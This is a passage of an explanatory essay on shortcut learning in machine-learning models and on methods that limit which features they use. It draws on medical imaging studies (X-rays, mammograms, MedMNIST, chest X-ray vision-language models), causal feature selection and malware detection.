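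An experiment with people provides better evidence. The team asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The team warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
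|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had no warning became somewhat more doubtful about the shortcut model when they saw explanations, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and a concept test rejected it. A concept test can check for tags only after somebody has thought of them.

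Later researchers have tried to improve on this. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when nobody knows the shortcut, and argues that some types may be able to detect it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tested its method on dog pictures, some of which had a coloured patch in the corner. The method's heat maps concentrated more on the patch as the share of dog pictures with it rose. The experimenters knew where the patch was, so this does not show that someone unaware of it would have found it.

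*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses a statistical test instead of inspecting single images. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each of three models, and compares the rankings across the whole dataset. This could reveal a tag that always appears in the same corner, but it is less suited to a blur or colour cast that covers the whole picture.

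A more basic limit of heat maps, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), is that they show which parts of an image affect a model's prediction but not what the model responds to there. When the important regions looked alike in different classes, heat maps did not help people understand the model, however faithful they were. Different methods also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites evidence that someone can manipulate a heat map almost arbitrarily while hardly changing the prediction.

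### Race in X-rays

Leaving a characteristic out of the data can do little to exclude it when a model uses images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from a scan. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from datasets they had not trained on, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

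The team could not work out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and models that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Removing information about bone density left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. The networks still did well on images so heavily filtered that nobody could make out any anatomy. A ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole, and covering the regions that heat maps marked as important lowered the AUC to no less than 0.67, so there is no obvious part of the picture to crop out.

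Other studies have found weaker effects. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Race was harder to predict, the results did not generalize well, and the networks seemed to infer it from known confounders. An earlier study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays reached an AUC of only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest may be due to how it reused networks trained on other data. How much demographic information a model can extract from a scan may therefore depend on the type of scan and the patients.

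A network's success at predicting race also proves only that the information is available. A network trained to find pneumonia might not use it. But as long as the information is available, deleting race from the records does not prevent a model from using it. Gichoya and colleagues cite research on chest X-ray models that received only the image and still performed differently across racial groups. In use, such models would wrongly classify more Black and female patients as healthy than white and male ones.

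Removing everything that correlates with race could also do harm. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients felt, which offered a way to reduce previously unexplained racial disparities in pain.

### Penalising reliance on marked regions

When people do know which part of an input should not matter, they can say so during training. Ross and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons". Someone first marks the irrelevant part of each image, such as a hospital tag. The marks form a mask $m$, with a 1 for every irrelevant pixel and a 0 for every relevant one. Training then minimises

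$$\ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss. The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, and multiplying it by $m$ keeps only the marked pixels. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the model is penalized for their influence, and the last term penalizes large weights. Since the gradient is also a simple kind of heat map, the penalty acts on the model's explanation.

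A model can satisfy this penalty and still use the shortcut. Suppose the output jumps from "healthy" to "ill" when the brightness of a tag passes 0.5, and the tag in every training image has a brightness of either 0 or 1. At both values a tiny change in brightness doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the penalty are zero, and the heat map is blank over the tag even though the tag decides the answer.

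Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere within a certain range:

$$\ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert \le \epsilon} \lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\rVert$$

Here $\xi$ is a change to the marked pixels, of size at most $\epsilon$. In the example, a range of 0.6 includes the jump, but 0.3 is too small to reach it. If the gradient for the marked pixels stays below 0.1 throughout a range of 0.6, no change to them within that range can move the output by more than 0.06. This version therefore restricts the model's behavior as well as its explanation, but only within the range.

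Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network. Ghitu and colleagues approximate it with random samples, a directed search, or a calculated upper bound, and only the bound rules out a jump that the search missed. They report about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods, and say that marking a fifth of the training examples can be enough. Someone still has to draw the mask, which is possible for a tag but not for whatever reveals a patient's race in an X-ray.

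### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer adds up the features that earlier layers compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) suspected that many networks learn good features alongside the shortcut but give the shortcut too much weight. Their repair has four steps.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
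2. Collect a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the network recognises water birds by the water, the set needs equal numbers of water birds and land birds on each background.
3. Keep the earlier layers fixed and record the features $z_1, \dots, z_d$ that they compute for each example.
4. Fit new weights $w_i$ and a new constant $b$ for the last layer:

$$P(y = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i z_i)}}$$

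To check their suspicion, they trained networks on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. When 95% of the birds were on the matching background, the network's accuracy on its worst group was 73.8%. That rose to 93.7% when the team replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%, which showed that it had learned what the birds looked like.

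A short second round of training can undo much of a model's reliance on a shortcut that somebody has identified. Kirichenko and colleagues needed only minutes on one graphics processor to do this, even for large networks. This qualifies the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that a limit on which features a model uses has to be imposed during training.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the repair on photographs of skin. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin and none of the malignant ones did, so the team pasted patches into some malignant photographs for the test. The table gives the share of each group that the network classified correctly.

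| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All test images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

The retrained network misses far fewer cancers, but among people with benign moles and no patch, false alarms rise from about 6 in 100 to 22 in 100. The patch may not have been the main problem, since the original network missed malignant tumours about equally often with and without it. The original training data contained over seven times as many benign images as malignant ones, whereas the retraining data had equal numbers. Equalising the numbers would by itself make a network more likely to classify an image as malignant. Le and colleagues also found internal units that respond to the mole when there is no patch and to the patch when there is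 one, and new weights cannot separate these two uses.

By the last layer, the network may also have lost the information it needs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers and improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on several standard tests.

### Forcing predictions through named concepts

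A concept bottleneck, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, decides the vocabulary in advance. One part of the model, $g$, turns an X-ray into scores for concepts that doctors have chosen, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. Another part, $h$, makes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Developers can train both together by minimising

$$\ell_y\big(h(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_k \ell_k\big(g_k(x),\, c_k\big)$$

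where $c_k$ is the correct value of concept $k$ and $\ell_k$ measures the error in its score. Someone has to label every concept in the training images, which usually takes far more work than labelling the diagnosis. In return, a doctor who sees that the model has wrongly reported a bone spur can correct the score and get a new diagnosis.

The bottleneck restricts what reaches the final step, but not how the model arrives at each score. The model might detect "bone spur" partly from a hospital tag, much as Rudin's bird network might match two throats by a pattern that nobody can see. A score can also carry extra information. If a model gives a bone spur a score of 0.70 when there is no tag and 0.71 when there is one, the final step can learn to use the difference. Rounding each score to yes or no removes this signal, but also removes useful information about the spur's severity. A bottleneck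 also can't use a sign that nobody put on the list.

### Removing concepts while fine-tuning a language model

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, and it may learn something they didn't intend. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, tries to prevent this without changing the texts. Researchers look for directions in the model's internal activations, read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and decide which directions the task should not depend on. During fine-tuning they remove each unwanted direction $v$, scaled to length 1, from the activations $a$:

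$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

If $a$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), removing the part of $a$ along $v$ leaves (0, 4). The new training cannot use the removed part. Afterwards the researchers stop removing it and run the model normally, hoping it has learned to do the task another way. Unlike last-layer retraining, this method does not need examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

How far a model can be repaired after training depends on whether a direction in its activations stands for what people think it does. Researchers often obtain directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model then writes a description of each unit from sample texts. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried this with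 Llama 3.1, an openly available model. They could extract units and steer the model's output with them, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing units with similar themes.

Ronge and colleagues turned units up or down in a finished model, so their results are only indirect evidence about ablating units during training. The results still suggest that researchers might remove a direction with a misleading description, or remove the right one but leave a near-duplicate that has the same effect.

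### How cheap the repairs are

Computing time is a small part of what a repair requires. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repairs under conditions that a hospital might face. Most tests used 1,000 images, 800 of them for training, and the smallest groups had only eight training images each. Delzer and Bender built most of the shortcuts themselves. In version A of a dataset, the shortcut appears in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In version B, it appears in half of one class and 2% of the other.

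Besides last-layer retraining, they tested four repairs. The first gives more weight to whichever group the model handles worst. The second is a projection, which sets the value along the shortcut's direction to its average in images without the shortcut. The third penalizes the model's sensitivity to that direction. The fourth uses counterfactuals, images altered just enough to change the model's answer. An expert checks each one, and if its true class has not changed, it joins the training data with its original label.

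The table gives the average accuracy across groups, in per cent, when the researchers supplied correct group labels to the methods that need them.

| Dataset | Before | Last layer | Worst group | Projection | Penalty | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Tissue slides, A | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue slides, B | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
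| Smiling faces, B | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair, A | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |

On four of these datasets, the penalty column shows better answers on images where the shortcut misleads, so the penalty changed the model and not only its explanation. It brought no improvement on version B of the tissue slides. Last-layer retraining looks weak partly because it had only 32 images in most tests, and because Delzer and Bender took them from the original training data, against the advice of the method's inventors. It did much better on the follicle images, where it had 372.

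Few developers will have group labels ready. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them automatically by sorting heat maps into clusters, but failed on four of their nine dataset versions. The successes sometimes took a long search, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same. Last-layer retraining on the follicle images reached 76.1% with the automatic labels, instead of 82.7%.

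It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. In most tests, each of the smallest groups had only two images for choosing between versions of the repaired model. A version that is right on half of such images would get both right a quarter of the time.

Counterfactuals need no group labels and can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, because the altered image shows what the model responded to. But the procedure made four altered images for each original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. The researchers used a model trained on balanced data in place of the expert, but a hospital with enough balanced data to train such a model could use it directly. A human expert would also reject any change they could not see. If an altered image contained a real but unfamiliar sign of disease, the expert would say that nothing had changed, and retraining would teach the model to ignore the sign.

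### Features that nobody has named

Most of these repairs require someone to have already named, marked or labelled the feature. They work well when the feature is a tag in the corner of an image and plenty of images lack it, but they help much less with a blur that nobody has noticed, or with the unidentified features a network uses to infer a patient's race. Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to identify the feature first, but it works only on features that a small change can flip.

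Waiting is therefore safest for a developer who can test the model under the conditions where it will be used, has enough examples of the cases where a shortcut would fail, and can withdraw the model if it does badly. Those tests can show that something is wrong before anyone knows which feature is responsible. Even a model retrained on the same data needs new tests, because a new random seed can change how it behaves outside its training conditions.

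## Medicine: what a limit on features costs and what it protects

London's case against limiting features assumes that a limit makes medical models less accurate. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Coenraad Mouton and colleagues measured how one kind of limit affects accuracy by comparing networks trained to avoid non-robust features with ordinary networks. The limited networks were less accurate on images like those in the training data, but usually more accurate on images with blur, noise and other faults. The limit's value to a hospital therefore depends partly on how many faulty images the hospital expects.

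### Five sets of medical images

The team used five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each dataset, they trained three networks of the same design. The first was trained on the original images and could use any feature. The second was trained with an objective that discourages non-robust features, so it relied mainly on robust ones.

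For the third network, the team repeated the mislabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with random targets, so the network had little except non-robust features to learn from. The team changed no pixel's brightness by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255, so a radiologist would have seen ordinary scans with wrong labels.

The team reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so that common classes do not dominate. On unaltered images, the third network scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would score 50%. The network that relied mainly on robust features scored 83.68% on the pneumonia X-rays, about two points higher than the third network.

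These scores may overstate what non-robust features achieve alone, because Mouton and colleagues did not repeat the test with fixed targets, which would have guarded against the leakage Goh found.

### How TRADES discourages non-robust features

The second network learned with TRADES, a form of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It minimises

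$$\ell_{CE}\big(y, f(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^{*})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, which falls as the network gives the correct class $y$ a higher probability. In the second term, $\delta^{*}$ is the most damaging permitted change to the image that a short search can find. KL measures how far this change moves the network's probabilities, and it is zero if they stay the same. The weight $\beta$, which Mouton and colleagues set to 5, determines how much that movement counts.

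In an invented example, network A gives an X-ray of a pneumonia patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, but an attacker can lower that to 60%. With $\beta$ = 5, its total loss is 0.105 + 5 × 0.226, or about 1.24. Network B gives the same X-ray only 80%, but an attacker can lower that no further than 75%, so its total loss is 0.223 + 5 × 0.007, or about 0.26. Network A has the lower loss under ordinary training, which uses only the first term, but B has the lower loss under TRADES for any $\beta$ above about 0.54.

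The 2019 paper derives this objective by splitting a model's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error is the share it gets right but a small change can flip. On PathMNIST, the network trained with TRADES scored 76.08% on unaltered images and 57.45% under a strong attack, so its natural error was about 24 points and its boundary error about 19. The ordinary network had a natural error of only about 11 points, but an attacker could flip nearly all of its correct answers.

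The training objective does not depend on whether a person can name a feature. Mouton and colleagues show that the TRADES network's heat map for one kidney scan followed the anatomy more closely than the ordinary network's. They call non-robust features generally uninterpretable, but they did not ask radiologists to interpret any.

### When the limit pays for itself

The corrupted test images had faults such as blur, noise, altered contrast and compression errors. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, for the two image sets for which the paper reports every figure.

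| Network | PathMNIST, familiar | PathMNIST, corrupted | OctMNIST, familiar | OctMNIST, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 88.55 | 24.89 | 82.90 | 27.72 |
| Mainly robust features | 76.08 | 45.78 | 72.60 | 60.90 |

These figures allow a break-even calculation, which is simple arithmetic and not a result from the paper. It works like the earlier one for a single feature, but leaves out the cost of training and review. If the limit costs $a$ points on familiar images and gains $b$ points on corrupted ones, it raises overall accuracy when the share $p$ of corrupted images satisfies

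$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

On PathMNIST, $a$ is 12.47 and $b$ is 20.89, so the limit gives a net benefit once more than about 37% of the images are corrupted. On OctMNIST, $a$ is 10.30 and $b$ is 33.18, so the threshold is about 24%.

Neither network would be much use to a hospital at these thresholds. With 37% of its slides corrupted, both PathMNIST networks would be right about 65% of the time, and the hospital would do better to repair its equipment. A hospital that can recognise corrupted images could use both networks. If 20% of the slides were corrupted and staff sent exactly those to the network with the limit, accuracy would be 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary network and 70.0% for the limited one alone. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a cancer is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

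Across the five image sets, discouraging non-robust features lowered performance on familiar images by 2 to 12 points. On corrupted images, it raised performance by 8 to 33 points on most sets, but not on PneumoniaMNIST. There, the TRADES network was not the best, and the network trained on mislabelled images also did well, so a feature that an attacker can flip may still be useful when images are blurred or noisy.

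The study also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which lose most of the fine detail that a specialist would examine. All the faults were artificial, and all the networks had the same design. Mouton and colleagues point out that they did not train any network on blurred or noisy images, though such training might have protected it without discouraging non-robust features.

### Shortcuts in hospital X-rays

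Hospitals differ in more than image quality. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*). The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 X-rays of people without the disease came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore label every image correctly just by identifying its source.

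The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse elsewhere, even though both the positive and the negative images came from one region. Simpler models lost just as much performance. The drop remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray, so mild cases with healthy-looking lungs did not explain it.

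Heat maps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The team tested whether these markers affected the prediction by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. A marker in the style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Both changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

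A test at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can score well at both without using any information from the lungs. A chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, could mislead testers in the same way. It indicates a collapsed lung in almost any hospital, but it appears in an X-ray only after someone has made the diagnosis. A model that relied on the drain could pass tests at new hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

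This is a problem for London and Durán, who both rely on tests in new settings to expose unreliable models. TRADES would help no more against a side marker or a drain than against the ruler. Side markers and drains are also easy to recognise, so a limit would have to admit only features that experts accept as signs of the disease.

### Right answers without the image

Some newer medical vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words, can score well without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The researchers replaced the X-ray with one that reversed the correct answer. A model that had used the relevant sign in the X-ray should then change its answer.

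One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed, and another changed its answers, but not in line with the correct ones. Four systems used the image but still kept about half of their correct answers after the image swap. A medical model that received only the question text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that received the X-ray. On questions that required the image, the best vision-language model beat the text-only one by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy. The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the relevant part of the image than in those that did not.

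*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Its researchers trained a small, text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models in the comparison, some of which were over a hundred times larger. It had the advantage of training on questions from the same benchmark, and many answers can evidently be inferred from the questions alone. The result is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about how the larger models would behave in a clinic. The text-only model also wrote descriptions of the X-rays much like those from models with access to the images, so a doctor who read only the descriptions could not have told that it had not been given the images.

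*MIRAGE* and other recent papers call this behaviour a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why ordinary training permits it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = \text{information the image adds once the question is known}$$

The left side is the loss of the best model that ignores the image minus the loss of the best model overall. Suppose the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" is "no" for 90% of the training images. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average loss of about 0.33, so reading the image perfectly can reduce the loss by only 0.33. If the answers were evenly split, it could reduce the loss by 0.69. The paper also suggests that the language part of a model has already had so much training that it learns the task first and leaves the image part little to learn.

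In the same paper's tests, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions. That figure is hard to interpret, because five models guessing independently at random would get at least one right answer on 76% of four-option questions. A more useful finding is that the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the subject area.

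Comparing a model's answers with and without the image is a simple check, but a model may give the same answer both times and still have used the image when it had it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone doesn't reveal whether a model ignored an image it received. Replacing the X-ray with one whose correct answer is the opposite gives better evidence. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) argues that stress tests should be a core part of evaluating medical models, because ordinary benchmark scores had hidden such weaknesses.

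### Features from medical articles

A developer might prevent some of these failures by choosing a model's features from medical knowledge. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues did this in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) with a concept bottleneck, which makes the model base every prediction on a fixed list of named signs.

1. A language model searched 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and wrote 150 questions about visible signs, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?"
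2. Another language model read the reports that accompanied a large collection of X-rays and noted which signs each report implied. The team used these notes to train a detector for every sign. Skin photographs had no reports, so GPT-4V wrote captions for them.
3. A final layer learned how much weight $W$ to give each sign, with a penalty for weights that contradict medical knowledge:

$$\frac{1}{N \cdot N_C}\,\big\lVert \tanh(W) - W_{\text{prior}} \big\rVert_1$$

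Here $N$ is the number of diagnoses and $N_C$ is the number of signs. A language model sets each entry of $W_{\text{prior}}$ to +1 if the sign should make the diagnosis more likely and to −1 if the sign should make it less likely. If the entry is +1, a weight of 2 adds about 0.04 to the sum, while a weight of −2 adds about 1.96.

To test the method, the team built ten datasets with a perfect shortcut. In one, the training images of ill patients showed one sex and those of healthy patients the other, and the test images reversed this. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, while the shortcut held, after the reversal, and on ten other datasets with no planted shortcut.

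| Model | X-ray, holds | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, holds | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Network taught the signs, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Bottleneck plus an opaque part | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| Bottleneck | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

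The bottleneck did much better than the ordinary network after the reversal. By the same arithmetic, it would be the better choice once the shortcut was misleading in more than about 14% of X-ray cases or 30% of skin cases. Compared with the first network in the table, it scored no lower on ordinary X-rays but about six points lower on ordinary skin images. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker skin results to the lack of large collections of skin images with reports.

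The two middle rows help separate the effect of the limit from the effect of extra medical knowledge. On X-rays, a network that learned the signs but could still use other features showed most of the same improvement after the reversal. On skin images, it showed only about half. When the team combined the bottleneck with an opaque part that could use any feature, most of the protection disappeared.

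The protection was also uneven. When the shortcut was the hospital that supplied a skin image, the bottleneck scored 77.5% after the reversal, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary network. In the similar test for X-rays it scored 52.3%, about the same as chance, and when the shortcut was age it scored 38.8%. The detectors' scores probably still carried some information about the source or the patient's age. Two medical students rated a sample of the X-ray signs at 3.70 out of 4 for relevance but only 2.77 for how easily someone could verify them in an image, so even a sign that appears in the medical literature can evidently be hard for a person to check.

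### Causal variables in new settings

Another way to choose features is to keep only causes of the outcome, in the hope that they affect it the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, work, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different groups or places. They called a variable causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to influence it.

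For diabetes, 4 of the 25 variables passed: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity went into a looser category of arguable causes, because diabetes treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure failed altogether, because diabetes can cause it.

Models that used every variable were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both on familiar data and in new settings. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal variables did little more than predict the most common outcome. Adding variables that the outcome itself influences improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks that had them. The researchers tried 500 random selections of variables for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, and they all left out the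 skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation. Suppose 30% of 70-year-old smokers have diabetes in every region, and regions differ only in how many such people live there. The best prediction for each person is then the same everywhere, and a model that ignores a useful variable can only do worse. They add that causal methods might still be useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia caught outside hospital, the problem behind the asthma example.

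*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the causal variables were unstable, because their relationship to the outcome changed between settings. On this reading, the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these data, and the full models did better because they could also use non-causal variables that stayed reliable. That is a fair criticism of the study as a test of the theory, but it is little help to a developer who has to choose variables today, since experts chose these causes carefully and still picked unstable ones.

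### A readable model of breast cancer risk

Mirai is an opaque network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), including senior researcher Cynthia Rudin, tried to find out what Mirai relies on and to build an interpretable substitute.

The team gave Mirai pairs of images in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. It predicted a low risk every time, even when the image showed a suspicious lesion, so it evidently depends on differences between the two breasts. The substitute, AsymMirai, uses only those differences. It keeps Mirai's first layers, which turn each image into features, and compares the left and right breasts at each location. It finds the area with the largest difference in each of two views and averages the two differences to get a risk score. A radiologist can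 see on the mammogram which areas produced the score.

The readable model was less accurate at every time span. Its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 within five years, compared with 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues describe the performance as similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap, but their direct comparison found a significant difference (P < .001 at five years). A loss of 0.05 is large for this task. In another study, described in *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and a standard model based on clinical risk factors had 0.61. The readable model might therefore lose much of Mirai's advantage over existing methods. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, and this is at least a case where her own team's readable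 model did worse.

In return, doctors can spot some of the mistakes. In three examples of false alarms, the marked area showed the cause: an implant missing from one view, a badly positioned breast, and harmless calcium deposits. Mirai also gave two of these women a high risk score but did not indicate why. AsymMirai did much better when it marked the same area in successive screenings, with a three-year AUC of 0.92 among 183 patients. This may be less useful than it sounds, because most of these patients had changed little between screenings and had a very low risk of cancer.

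AsymMirai did not correct Mirai's weaker performance for African American patients. Its three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for Mirai. Both models use the same first layers, and fewer than 4% of the images used to train those layers came from African American patients. These layers also make AsymMirai only partly interpretable. A radiologist can see where the breasts differ but not which features of the tissue the network compared, much as with Rudin's bird network.

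We also don't know whether the readable model works better in new hospitals, because its data came from one institution. Mirai's performance seems to vary. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports that Mirai scored 0.63 among Mexican women whose mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines and 0.55 among those whose mammograms came from another's, where guessing scores 0.5. The margins of error were wide enough that the machines might make no difference.

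### Why the results differ

Yang's bottleneck helped in new conditions and Nastl and Hardt's causal variables did not, largely because the two studies tested different kinds of change. Yang and colleagues built a shortcut that was always right during training and always wrong in the test, so any model that used it would fail. Nastl and Hardt used natural differences between groups and places, which were milder, and most of the variables that predicted well in one setting still did so in the next.

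The two limits also removed different things. Pneumonia causes the cloudy areas that doctors look for in an X-ray, so a rule that allowed only causes of the disease would exclude its clearest signs. Yang's bottleneck kept such signs and was designed to exclude everything else. The strict causal rule removed much more information, keeping only 5 of 7,491 variables for predicting deaths in hospital. AsymMirai also imposes a severe limit by reducing an entire mammogram to how much the two breasts differ, so its loss of accuracy is not surprising.

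Nastl and Hardt's result offers little support for using features that nobody can name. Their models started from recorded variables that a competent person could name, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. They show that discarding known variables is usually a mistake when conditions change only a little, but the choice in medical imaging is often whether to use patterns that have no name.

In all these cases, a feature needs to stay linked to the disease when conditions change. A developer can measure whether it does with data from many hospitals. If they have data from only one, they can partly rely on medical knowledge instead, because doctors have seen many of the signs described in textbooks and research articles across a wide range of patients and hospitals. For a sign that doctors have never described, the developer still needs data from many hospitals.

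## Security: features that an attacker can change

People who write malware profit when a detector classifies their program as harmless, so they look for the features it relies on and change those that are easy to change. A feature's past accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work next month. In medicine, data from many hospitals can show which signs of a disease are dependable, because tumours do not change their appearance in response to better detectors.

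*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) mentions the author field of a PDF file, which helps to identify malicious files only because attackers are lazy about such details. Suppose 90% of malicious files and 5% of harmless ones leave it blank. In any stored collection of such files, a blank field is strong evidence that a file is malicious, but it becomes useless once attackers start typing in a name.

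Attacks also change quickly. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, cite a figure that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. They warn against randomly splitting old and new files into training and test sets, because the model then learns from attacks that appeared later than some of the files it is tested on. Testing only on later files avoids this, but it still measures how well the model detects attacks designed against earlier detectors, not the ones people will design against this model.

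Research on images usually assumes that an attacker can make only changes too small to notice. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that this assumption makes no sense for malware, because victims never look at a program's bytes. An attacker can double the size of a password-stealing program as long as it still steals passwords. A feature therefore has to withstand any change that leaves the attack working, however large.

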